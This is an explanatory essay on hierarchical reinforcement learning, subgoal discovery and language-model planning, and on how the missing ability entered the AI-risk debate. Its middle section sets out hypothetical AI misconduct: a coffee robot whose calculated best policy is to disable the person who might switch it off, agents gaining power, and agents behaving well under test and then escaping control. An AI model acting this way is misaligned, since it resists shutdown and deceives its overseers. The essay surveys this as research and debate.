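A hierarchy can also fail because its upper level sets a subgoal that the lower level can't reach. In one test run of h-DQN, the upper network chose the key, and the character died when it ran into the skull. In the next attempt, the upper network chose a ladder and then the key, and the character reached both. The key was a sensible subgoal but too far away for the lower network to reach in one stage.

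HIRO's upper level can request a move of up to 10 units in each horizontal direction, even if a wall is in the way. In Ant Maze, the target lies straight ahead of the starting point, behind a solid block. If the upper level requests a point on the far side of the block, the lower level can earn its best available reward by pressing the robot against the wall. The upper level has to learn from the whole task's reward that this request doesn't help.

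Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), which Levy and colleagues developed around the same time, sometimes tests whether the lower level can reach a subgoal and penalises the upper level if it cannot. It also learns from failures by relabelling the state the agent reached as the one requested. Levy and colleagues claimed, in a passage quoted by The Gradient, that HIRO learns less efficiently from sparse reward because it lacks this second technique. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared HIRO's and HAC's relabelling in Ant Maze and found that both sped up learning, HIRO's more than HAC's. The comparison covers only one maze, so it doesn't settle which is better in general.

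### Where the gain came from

HIRO's results looked like strong evidence that agents need a separate level for subgoals. But Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, found that most of the benefit came from better exploration. They tested four possible explanations on simulated ant tasks that included the maze, the movable obstacle and pushing a block to a target:

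| Possible benefit | Why it might help | Their finding |
|---|---|---|
| Training over longer steps | Reward reaches earlier decisions faster | It helps, but a flat agent can get the same benefit by learning from several steps of reward at once |
| Exploring over longer steps | The agent keeps going in one direction and gets further | It helps, including for flat agents |
| Training on meaningful actions | Positions may be easier to learn about than forces on joints | It makes almost no difference |
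| Exploring with meaningful actions | Random positions lead to more varied experience than random twitches | It helps, including for flat agents |

A random walk shows why longer steps help exploration. An agent that takes 100 unit steps, each randomly forwards or backwards, typically ends up about 10 units from where it started. If it picks a new direction only every ten steps, it typically ends up about 32 units away.

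To separate hierarchy's effect on exploration from its effect on learning, the experimenters trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO, drawing 30 per cent of its training data from HIRO's experience and the rest from its own. The shadow agent could learn from places HIRO had reached, but it had to choose every primitive action itself. When it also learned from three steps of reward at a time, it performed about as well as HIRO on every task except the maze, where it was slightly worse. A flat agent with the same multi-step rewards but none of HIRO's data made almost no progress.

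The researchers then removed the hierarchy. In one method, the agent switched between a flat policy that pursued the task and another that practised walking to random points. In the other, it switched at random among five flat policies that all pursued the task. Each method matched HIRO on three of the four tasks, but each failed on a different one. Like the hierarchical agents, the flat ones used a separate neural network for each policy. Merging the networks made all the methods worse.

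Nachum and colleagues tested two hierarchy designs on four related tasks with one kind of robot. They did not test whether skills learned on one task help with another, which may be where hierarchies are most useful. They also gave the agents a convenient set of goals, the robot's x and y coordinates, to keep the comparison clean. Within those limits, the experiments show that a hierarchy can be important for finding a solution even when the agent doesn't need one to carry it out. The lack of a subgoal module is therefore weak evidence that an agent cannot complete a task with many stages.

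### Long games without a hierarchy

Flat policies also mastered games far longer than the ant tasks. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. A match lasts about 45 minutes at 30 frames a second, and the system acted on every fourth frame, so it took about 20,000 steps per match.

OpenAI estimated that OpenAI Five trained on about 45,000 years of play in ten months, by running many games at once. The designers rewarded it for intermediate results such as earning gold and destroying towers, and hand-written scripts handled some decisions, including which items to buy. The match used a restricted set of characters.

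DreamerV3, which Hafner and colleagues described in 2023, learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without recordings of human play. An episode could last 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes. The system learned a world model, which predicts the results of the agent's actions, and trained a flat policy on imagined sequences only 15 steps long. It used a learned estimate of the reward beyond the fifteenth step. Every agent the researchers trained found a diamond within 100 million steps.

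Here too, people had specified the intermediate steps. DreamerV3 received a point the first time in each episode that it reached one of twelve milestones, from collecting a log to making an iron pickaxe and finally finding a diamond. It had to learn how to reach each milestone and keep the earlier results that later ones required, but it could earn rewards without first working out that a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. Both systems show that a flat policy can carry out a long sequence of subtasks, but they are much weaker evidence that such a policy can discover the subtasks from a single distant goal.

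### Where the research stands

Klissarov and colleagues write in their 2025 overview that it is unclear what makes a good structure, or for which problems finding one helps. They compare a hierarchy to a software library. A programmer with unlimited time and one task might do best in assembly language, which gives precise control over the machine, but most large projects would be infeasible without reusable code. On this view, a test with a single task, like most of those above, probably understates the value of a hierarchy.

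Newer experiments suggest that hierarchies can do more than improve exploration. In OGBench, a 2024 benchmark by Park and colleagues, a learner trains on a fixed set of recorded behaviour and then has to reach goals that the experimenters choose. Its tasks include steering simulated robots through mazes, rearranging cubes and solving button puzzles. The learner can't collect new data, so a method can't do better by exploring more and has to make better use of the same recordings.

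In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), Park, Frans and colleagues tested standard methods on harder tasks of this kind, with up to a thousand times the usual amount of data. Many of the methods stopped improving well short of full success, which the researchers traced to the length of the tasks. In one-step Q-learning, an error can pass through 1,000 updates on its way back from a goal 1,000 steps away, but only 20 if each update spans 50 steps. Updates that span more steps and policies that choose subgoals both helped performance keep rising with more data. Exploration cannot explain these gains, since the data were fixed, so the 2019 finding doesn't hold in every setting.

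AgentOWL combines several earlier ideas. In *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model*, Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues (2026) tested it on three Atari games with sparse reward: Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye. The agent receives a sequence of goals, such as touching a particular platform or rope, and learns an option for each. An option can call options learned earlier, so the hierarchy can have many levels.

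The agent also learns a world model that skips the individual steps and predicts which goals an option will have achieved when it stops. The agent can try out sequences of up to four options in this model before using them in the game. When the agent has no good way to reach a new goal, a language model picks a goal the agent can already achieve as an intermediate step. To limit problems caused by changes in the lower-level options, the program discards an episode from an option's training data if the episode used a lower-level option that was both unreliable and had little training.

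Piriyakulkij and colleagues counted an option as mastered when it succeeded in at least half of its last 100 attempts. Flat learners were ahead early in training but levelled off, and AgentOWL went on to master more options in all three games. In Pitfall, within 5 million steps, it mastered several distant goals that none of the other methods reached. It generally needed more data without the language model's suggestions or the rule for discarding episodes.

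In another test, the agent started from an unfamiliar place in Private Eye. After it had learned one new option, for getting back to the usual starting place, it achieved three old goals in all of 100 attempts without further training. Without the new option, its success rates were 2, 1 and 26 per cent. The agent did reuse its skills, but this was an easy case because the new option returned it to the situation it had trained in.

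Ten years after h-DQN, Piriyakulkij and colleagues' agent for playing Montezuma's Revenge still depended on people to tell it which objects could be subgoals. The researchers chose the rooms, defined the goals and put them in order of difficulty by hand. They note that the agent can fail at a hard goal if it hasn't first learned the easier ones that lead to it. The agent also received a list of the objects on the screen and their coordinates instead of the pixels.

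All of these test worlds are tiny beside an ordinary office task, even when an attempt takes many steps:

| System | World | Longest or typical attempt | Help with the subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | Simulated robot among blocks | 500 steps (50 simulated seconds) | A reward at every step for being near the target |
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | About 20,000 steps (45 minutes) | Rewards for intermediate results |
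| DreamerV3 | Minecraft | 36,000 steps (30 minutes) | Rewards for twelve milestones |
| AgentOWL | Selected rooms in three Atari games | 1,000 steps | A hand-ordered list of goals |

HIRO's 10 million training steps amount to 20,000 full attempts at a 50-second task. A person who spent one working day on each attempt would need about 80 years to attempt a company budget that many times. The budget also depends on emails, spreadsheets and colleagues, and no program can reset them all after a mistake. A program can calculate a simulated robot's distance from its target by subtracting coordinates, but no such formula measures how far a half-finished budget is from one the finance director will approve.

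## How the missing ability entered the argument about AI risk, 2019 to 2024

For decades, the problem of getting a machine to find its own subgoals mainly interested the researchers working on it. In 2019 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, made it part of an argument about whether people can stay in control of machines.

### Russell's missing breakthrough

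In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) describes four problems that would remain unsolved even if researchers combined all their best ideas in one system: understanding language and common sense, learning concepts that build on earlier ones, discovering actions, and managing the system's own thinking. By "discovering actions" he means inventing the larger steps, such as buying a plane ticket, that make up a long plan.

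Russell estimates that getting a doctorate takes about a trillion motor commands. A student plans in larger steps, which language and culture supply. In 1910, getting a seat on a plane took research, letters and negotiation with aviation pioneers, but today it is a single step in a plan. In a 2020 interview on the Mindscape podcast, *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, Russell said that in some sense the intelligence lies in these inherited steps and not in the individual.

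Russell said on the Mindscape podcast that people had used planners with hand-written hierarchies to organise a month of factory work, about 600 million operations, but that programs had no way to build such hierarchies themselves. His example was a robot that knows only that it can send currents to its motors. Engineers can train it to stand by rewarding it for raising its head, but only because they already know what standing is. Russell wants the robot to discover for itself that standing is worth doing because it makes walking, shaking hands and looking over walls possible.

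He calls this ability "the most important step needed to reach human-level AI". In 2019 he suspected that nobody had the complete answer, but thought somebody might find it at any moment by combining existing ideas in the right way. He connects the ability with danger because a machine that had it could look further ahead than people and take more information into account. In a conflict, it would anticipate people's every move, as computers did against the world champions at chess and Go.

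Russell's claim about decomposition concerns the path to human-level AI, and the danger he has in mind is a conflict with a machine that plans better than we do. He also sees dangers in systems that lack this ability. In the same book, he blames the simple algorithms that select social media content for making users' political views more extreme. In a Carnegie Council (2020) interview, he warned that autonomous weapons could kill enormous numbers of people without being very smart, because their owners can launch as many as they like.

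The weight he gave the ability varied. In *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, a getAbstract interview about the book, he again picked planning over long time scales as the most important of four missing breakthroughs. On Mindscape, he named it as one of about half a dozen. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) lists it with language understanding and cumulative learning, without ranking them, and calls it overly optimistic to think that more data or computing power would be enough.

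In a 2019 newsletter about the book, Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at Russell's research centre, had already questioned whether such breakthroughs were needed. He could imagine powerful AI systems emerging from learning alone, and thought OpenAI and DeepMind were implicitly making that assumption. He added that this would change the risks. A system that learns to plan may also learn to pursue a goal other than the one its designers trained it for, a problem researchers call inner alignment.

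### Konidaris on why a general agent needs abstraction

Konidaris (2019), in *On the necessity of abstraction*, gives a reason to think that a general-purpose agent needs this ability. He starts with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself to play chess at a superhuman level in about four hours. Its designers represented the board as an 8-by-8 grid, in which each square is empty or holds one of six types of piece in one of two colours, and gave it the legal moves as its actions. A robot that comes across a chessboard gets only a video image and can act only by driving its motors. The lighting, the style of the pieces and the number of joints in its arm affect what it sees and does, but have nothing to do with chess.

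In reinforcement learning terms, the robot always faces the same huge decision process, with camera images as states and motor commands as actions. Only the reward changes from task to task. Konidaris argues that to learn chess in a feasible amount of time, the robot has to build a much smaller decision process. It needs a state abstraction, which reduces the image to facts such as "there is a white pawn on e2", and an action abstraction, which combines thousands of motor commands into a single action such as "move the pawn to e4". He concludes that the ability to build a suitable representation of each new problem is "a precondition for general AI".

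The two abstractions also have to fit together. A robot that begins by dividing the world into abstract states may end up with states it has no way of moving between. If it instead learns skills first and then describes the world in terms of what they can do, its plans will be feasible, but only as good as its skills. Konidaris reports that choosing the best set of skills is NP-hard even in a very simple version of the problem, which means that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time.

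A learner may not need the best set of skills, however, and worst-case results are weak evidence about ordinary cases. Konidaris himself thinks deep neural networks succeed partly because their layers form state abstractions without anybody designing them. That makes Shah's suggestion more plausible, at least for states. Konidaris argues only about what a capable agent needs. He makes no claim about danger, so the argument about risk requires further premises.

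### From long plans to unwanted subgoals

Different writers supplied different parts of the risk argument. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. An AI system can achieve a large end by itself, such as taking control of a country's industry, only by following a long plan.
2. It can make and carry out a long plan only if it can break the end into subgoals.
3. A system that is good at finding subgoals will find some that nobody asked for, such as gaining money and computing power or preventing people from switching it off, because these help with almost any end.
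4. Therefore, the ability that would let a system complete large projects would also give it reasons to resist human control and better means of doing so.

The idea of unwanted subgoals is older than Russell's book. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced systems with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep anyone from changing their goals. Researchers call these instrumental subgoals, because the system pursues them only as a means to something else. In Russell's best-known example, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were.

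In a public Facebook exchange with LeCun in 2019, Russell turned the coffee example into a small decision process. The robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee, a person may switch it off on the way, and the robot can press a button that disables the person. Russell said the robot's best policy is to press the button, even though it has no survival instinct or desire for power.

Whether pressing is worth the robot's time depends on how long the task is. Suppose that at every step there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the person switches the robot off, and that the discount factor is 0.99. If the robot ignores the button, it completes a task of n steps with probability 0.999ⁿ. Pressing the button takes one extra step, during which the robot still runs the risk, and after that it is safe. The delay makes the reward worth 0.99 times as much. The robot therefore does better by pressing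 the button if

0.99 × 0.999 > 0.999ⁿ

The left side is about 0.989. For a task of 5 steps, the right side is 0.995, so the robot should leave the button alone. From 12 steps on, it should press the button. For a task of 1,000 steps, the right side is only 0.368, so pressing more than doubles the expected reward. Long plans matter so much to the argument because the unwanted subgoal becomes more valuable as the task gets longer. The argument also requires that the robot know what the button does and that its designers have given it no reason to care about anything except coffee.

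In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith made planning a formal part of the argument. The systems that worry him meet three conditions. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They are capable of what he calls agentic planning, which means they use a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They have strategic awareness, which means their model represents what they could do by gaining power over people.

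Carlsmith did not claim that such systems would inevitably cause a catastrophe. He gave a probability for each step by 2070, assuming that all the earlier steps had happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build systems that meet all three conditions | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building attractive ones that do | 40% |
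| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5 per cent, though Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. If we take his original numbers and assume that dangerous planners are certain to become feasible, the first step rises to 100 per cent and the total rises by only about half, to about 8 per cent. Most of the uncertainty was about what people would do with such systems and what the systems would aim at.

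Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) also separates the ability to plan from other traits that make an agent dangerous. It lists planning as one of six traits of a goal-directed agent. Others include flexibility (adapting plans when circumstances change) and scale (caring about effects over large distances and long times). The traits come in degrees, and a system can have some without the others. A system that could plan a thousand steps ahead but cared only about finishing its current task would have much less reason to gather resources for the future.

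Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in his 2023 essay *Ability to Solve Long-Horizon Tasks Correlates With Wanting Things in the Behaviorist Sense* that ability and motivation are harder to separate than this suggests. Soares counts a system as wanting a result if it keeps steering towards that result when something gets in the way, whether or not it feels anything. Any large new project runs into obstacles that nobody foresaw, and a system that doesn't keep looking for ways around them won't finish. Soares therefore thought that AI systems' weakness at long tasks and their apparent lack of desires were the same fact, and that both would change together.

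This is a good argument that competent long-term agents will be persistent, but it is less convincing about what goals they will pursue. A builder who is determined to finish a house doesn't normally bribe the inspector, because he also wants to stay within the law. Similarly, an AI system will treat human oversight as an obstacle only if none of its other aims rule that out. Soares expected training to produce aims that differ from what the designers intended, but that does not follow from persistence.

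### A proposal to ban the most capable planners

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), including Russell and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, turned the argument into a proposal for regulation in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon.

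Cohen and colleagues worry mainly about a reinforcement learner that plans far better than people do and whose reward people can withhold. Such an agent can secure more reward by removing those people from the process, if it gets the chance. They argue that long-term planning agents in general, including those that learn in other ways, have an incentive to deceive people and escape human control.

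They also argue that testing is unlikely to reveal the problem in a sufficiently capable agent. If the agent can tell it is being tested, it can behave well until the test ends. If it can't tell, the testers have to give it what looks like a real opportunity to escape control, and it might succeed. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from Russell's research centre, presents this as a dilemma.

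Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. Their proposal includes mandatory reporting and production controls, so that regulators could act before anyone finishes building a dangerous agent.

The definition covers any algorithm that chooses plans for their long-term results, so developers could not avoid the ban by building agents without a separate planning component. But it also covers a program that schedules a railway for the next ten years, so the ban's scope depends heavily on the words "sufficiently capable". Regulators would have to judge an agent's capability before it existed, using indirect signs such as the computing power that went into it. *Position* (2025) proposes basing regulation instead on the sequences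 of actions that an agent takes autonomously.

### Whether anyone needs a system with a long plan

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that this debate started from the wrong picture of advanced AI, that of a single mind pursuing a goal. That picture began as an idealised model of human decision makers. Drexler expected AI to develop as a collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. In a vaccine project, for example, one service might propose molecules, another might predict their side effects and a third might design trials. People would choose among the results and decide what to do next. Each service would break down its own task, but no AI system would pursue the project as a whole.

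Drexler thus denies that large achievements require an AI system with a long plan of its own. On his view, society could get most of the benefits of advanced AI without building such a system, and better AI would not necessarily lead to one. His argument is compatible with the claim that a system acting by itself would need a long plan.

The usual reply is economic. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that a system that acts for itself will outcompete one that waits for a person to approve each step, because the person is slow and expensive. A company that lets its planning service start the next stage automatically will finish sooner than a rival that holds a meeting to approve it. On this view, Drexler's arrangement is possible but unstable. The reply is weaker where mistakes are costly, since a drug company, for example, may willingly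 accept the delay and expense of a meeting.

Alex Turner, who had worked at Russell's centre, questioned a different step in a 2019 review, *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*. He doubted that every capable agent would pursue instrumental subgoals, and described an agent that chooses each action by predicting how highly a person would rate it after long reflection. Such an agent isn't trying to maximise anything in the future, so it has no obvious reason to disable its off switch. Turner thought that maximisation reliably produces policies that pursue instrumental subgoals, and that such policies are very unlikely to arise otherwise.

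A commenter on the review pointed out that such an agent would still have an incentive to hide facts that the person would rather not know. The agent would also have to work out what someone would think after long reflection, which may be as hard as learning what people want. Still, Turner's example shows that unwanted subgoals come from both an agent's planning ability and the way it chooses its actions.

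### LeCun's reasons for calm

LeCun agreed with Russell that AI systems lacked the essential ability to plan hierarchically, but he thought this made the risk less urgent. In May 2024 he wrote on X that researchers would need at least the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before urgently working out how to control systems much smarter than people. On the Lex Fridman Podcast that year, he said it would take at least a decade, and probably much longer, to get machines to learn hierarchical planning and the other missing abilities.

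He also denied that the ability would be dangerous once machines had it. In his view, people and other social animals seek dominance because evolution gave them that drive, and a machine would have it only if somebody put it there. He expected designers to build guardrails into the objectives of the planning systems he was working on. In the 2019 exchange about the coffee robot, he replied that the example would matter only if people clever enough to build superintelligent machines were foolish enough to give them such objectives without safeguards.

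Russell argues that the coffee robot doesn't need a drive for dominance, because disabling the person follows from its goal of getting the coffee. He responds to the point about safeguards by arguing that nobody knows how to write down everything people care about. In *If We Succeed* he says there is very little chance of specifying our objectives completely and correctly once AI systems leave the laboratory. If a designer forbids one bad shortcut, a capable planner can still look for another.

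On Mindscape in 2020, Russell said he expected seriously risky AI closer to the end of the century than to the middle, later than most of his colleagues did. He thought it reasonable to start worrying anyway, as we would about an asteroid due to hit the Earth in sixty or seventy years, so the disagreement was not mainly about dates. He also warned against relying on any such forecast. In September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Russell recounts how Leo Szilard read the report in the next morning's paper, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

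LeCun argues that engineers make a machine safe by building it and improving it. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he gave the example of the jet engine, which became extremely reliable over decades of careful work. This approach works if early failures are visible and small enough to learn from. Cohen and colleagues deny that this would be true of a sufficiently capable planner, since it could pass its tests and fail only when it had a real chance to take control. In 2024 neither side could settle the disagreement by experiment, because both believed that nobody had yet built such a machine.

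## Language models propose the subgoals, 2022 to 2026

Learners such as HIRO found their subgoals by acting, which takes far more practice than anyone could give a machine on an ordinary errand. Large language models could propose subgoals without that practice. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text, and its training material includes recipes, repair manuals, travel guides and project plans, so it can write a plausible list of steps for almost any goal. Many of these are the inherited steps that Russell described, which people have already written down. Once candidate subgoals were easy to generate, researchers could turn to whether a given agent could carry out the steps, and whether completing them would achieve the goal.

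### Matching the steps to a robot

A language model told about a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no use to a robot that doesn't have one. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a Google system that limits the model to steps the robot can perform. The robot has a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge", each with a policy and a value function. The researchers trained the value function with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so without discounting, the expected return is the chance that the skill will succeed from where the robot is now.

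To choose the next step, the program multiplies two numbers for every skill. One is the probability that the language model gives to the skill's description as the next line of the plan. The other is the estimated chance of success. Suppose the robot is in an empty part of the kitchen and the numbers are as follows:

| Skill | Language model's score | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
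| Pick up the sponge | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

If the robot used only the language score, it would try to grasp a sponge that isn't there. "Find a sponge" has the highest product, so the program adds that step to the plan and scores all the skills again. Once a sponge is in view, "pick up the sponge" might score 0.70 × 0.85, or about 0.60, and be chosen next. The cycle ends when "done" has the highest score.

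Ahn and colleagues gave the robot 101 instructions in a mock kitchen and had three people judge each attempt. The system chose a correct plan 84 per cent of the time and completed the task 74 per cent of the time. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81 and 60 per cent. When the system left the chance of success out of its calculation, correct plans in the mock kitchen fell to 67 per cent. The drop was steepest, from 64 to 18 per cent, for instructions where the right next step depended on what the robot had already done.

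Execution was often a bigger problem than planning. When the researchers added skills for using a drawer, the system planned all 21 requests correctly but completed a third of them. Its feasibility check covers only the next step, so a skill can pass the check and still leave the robot unable to finish the task later. The version they tested could not reliably detect when a skill had failed. Later robots pair a language-model planner more closely with a learned controller.

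### A library that grows

SayCan's robot could use only the skills that people had given it. Voyager, which Wang, Xie and colleagues described in 2023, wrote its own. It used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model, to play Minecraft:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the character's surroundings and possessions and proposes a task, such as making a stone pickaxe.
2. The program searches a library of earlier skills and gives GPT-4 the five that seem most relevant.
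3. GPT-4 writes a short computer program for the task, which can call those skills. If the program fails, GPT-4 gets the error messages and tries again.
4. Another call to GPT-4 judges whether the character has completed the task. If so, the new program goes into the library. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to something else.

A stored program works much like an option, and because it can call older programs, the hierarchy deepens as the agent plays. In 160 rounds, Voyager obtained 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as earlier language-model agents. The number fell by 93 per cent when the researchers replaced GPT-4's choice of tasks with a random one, and by 73 per cent when they removed the judgement in step 4, which detects failures.

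Unlike DreamerV3, Voyager received no rewards for milestones. But GPT-4's training text almost certainly included Minecraft guides that list the same milestones. Voyager also received its position and inventory as text and had ready-made functions for mining, crafting and navigating, so it didn't have to learn to interpret images or control its movements.

### Rewards from a language model

A reinforcement learner can also use a language model's subgoals as a source of reward. *Skill-Latent Rewards* (Shoaeinaeini and Harrison, 2026) does this with a system called SKILL-LR. Its main test is an 8-by-8 grid where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A language model proposes several lists of subgoals, and the researchers train an agent on each to find the best. The best list had only those three steps. A list of five, which also included walking to the key and to the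 door, did worse.

During training, an image-recognition model identifies the subgoal the agent is pursuing, and a formula from the language model scores the agent's progress towards it. Another network uses these scores to predict the final return. The reward for each step is the change in that prediction. If the prediction rises from 0.2 to 0.5 when the agent picks up the key, the agent immediately receives a reward of 0.3.

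In tests in very small worlds, SKILL-LR learned faster than the four methods that Shoaeinaeini and Harrison compared it with, but a flat learner that used only the reward at the end eventually caught up and in some cases finished about 5 per cent higher. They used four training runs, and only three in a harder world with two locked doors. The image model learned from subgoal labels that a program had read out of the simulator, and choosing the list of subgoals had already taken one training run per candidate.

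### Testing the plans

A list of steps can suit the agent and still be a bad plan. To test plans without human judges, researchers went back to symbolic planning, where a program can check every step. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University introduced the PlanBench benchmark in 2022. Its best-known tasks come from Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks, lifting one at a time and only if nothing is on top of it.

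PlanBench also has a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but changes the words. "Pick up" becomes "attack", for example, and "stack" becomes "overcome". A classical planner ignores what the words mean, so it does equally well on both versions. A model that relies on remembered text about stacking blocks should do worse on the disguised one. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues reported these results:

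| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with one worked example | 34% | 4% |
| o1-preview, with no example | 98% | 53% |

GPT-4's scores suggest that it depended heavily on familiar words. Most people would also find it easier to think about blocks than about "overcoming" nameless objects, but a drop from 34 per cent to 4 is hard to explain that way. OpenAI's o1-preview, trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, did far better. It still solved only 24 per cent of larger Blocksworld tasks that needed at least 20 steps. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave it 100 tasks with no solution, it wrote a full plan for 54 of them.

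TravelPlanner, a 2024 benchmark by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, tests models on planning trips of several days. The model can search for flights, hotels and restaurants. Its itinerary has to stay within the budget, respect the traveller's wishes and make sense, for instance by not including the same restaurant twice. GPT-4 produced a fully acceptable itinerary for 0.6 per cent of the requests. Many of its plans were nearly right, but a plan has to meet every requirement, so small chances of failure add up, as they do over a long list of subgoals.

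### Letting something else check

In 2023, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati tested whether GPT-4 planned better when it checked its own work. It solved 40 of 100 Blocksworld tasks in one attempt, 55 when it could criticise and revise its plans, and 88 when an ordinary program did the checking. When GPT-4 was the checker, it approved 38 of 45 invalid plans.

In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a general method based on such results. A language model generates a plan, outside checkers look for faults, and the model revises the plan until every checker accepts it or it runs out of attempts. If the checkers are correct and cover all the requirements, they will never accept a faulty plan. With up to 15 rounds of feedback, GPT-4 solved 82 per cent of Blocksworld problems but only about 10 per cent of those in the disguised version.

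These figures also show that a checker can't make up for poor proposals. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 15 attempts at 34 per cent would almost always produce a valid plan, and 15 attempts at 4 per cent would do so nearly half the time. Both actual results were much lower, even though GPT-4 received feedback. It seems to have failed repeatedly on the same tasks.

Another arrangement leaves the planning to a classical planner and uses the language model as a translator. The person states a goal in plain words, and the model turns it into PDDL, the standard language for describing planning tasks. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood of the company Filuta AI, 2026) tested six models on goals that video game testers had written informally. All six translated more than 92 per cent of the goals correctly, and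 the best reached 96 per cent. The remaining errors matter because a planner given a wrong translation will solve the wrong problem. Someone also has to describe the game's actions formally before the planner can start.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that models trained to reason, like o1-preview, still had a basic weakness. They tested several such models on four puzzles whose size could be gradually increased. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

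The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero as the puzzles grew. On the Tower of Hanoi, they began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take at least 127 and 255 moves. Near that size they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, the models still failed at about the same size.

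Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that he says the language model Claude Opus largely wrote, blamed the design of the tests. He made three main objections:

- Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, subject to rules about who may be together. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, it can't be done, but the models still got a zero.
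- Long solutions approach the limit on how much a model can write. In some outputs, models stated the pattern and stopped so as not to make the answer too long.
- The models could solve the Tower of Hanoi in another form. When he asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one. He describes these tests as preliminary because he ran too few for firm statistics.

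In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles. They replied that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. Lawsen estimates that a move takes about ten tokens (short pieces of text), so a solution with eight disks needs about 2,550, far below the models' limit of 64,000. He accepts that the failures come well before the limit, and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. But with eight disks, the models typically made an illegal or wrong move around move 40, so they were making mistakes, not choosing to stop.

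A replication supports part of each side's case. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that the length of the answer could not be the obstacle. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress. On solvable river-crossing puzzles, however, the model handled 100 pairs with a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work.

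Lawsen's program test shows that the models knew how to solve the puzzle, as expected for an exercise found in many programming textbooks. Shojaee and colleagues' test shows that they couldn't reliably apply a known method a few hundred times in a row. This weakness matters less when an agent can write and run a program to do the repetitive part, and more when each step needs a fresh judgement.

### A million moves without a mistake

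A few months later, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) described MAKER, a system that used language models to solve a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. It uses separate model calls for each move. Each call receives the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns one move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the call until one answer is a fixed number of votes ahead of any other. It discards answers that are very long or in the wrong format, because these are more often wrong.

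If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, the chance that the right one wins is

P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Suppose the model makes a mistake once in a thousand moves. Without voting, its chance of completing all the moves would be about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶. If a move needs a lead of three votes to be accepted, the chance of accepting a wrong one falls to about one in a billion, and the chance of completing the whole puzzle rises to 99.9 per cent. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes and used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, and the system made no mistakes.

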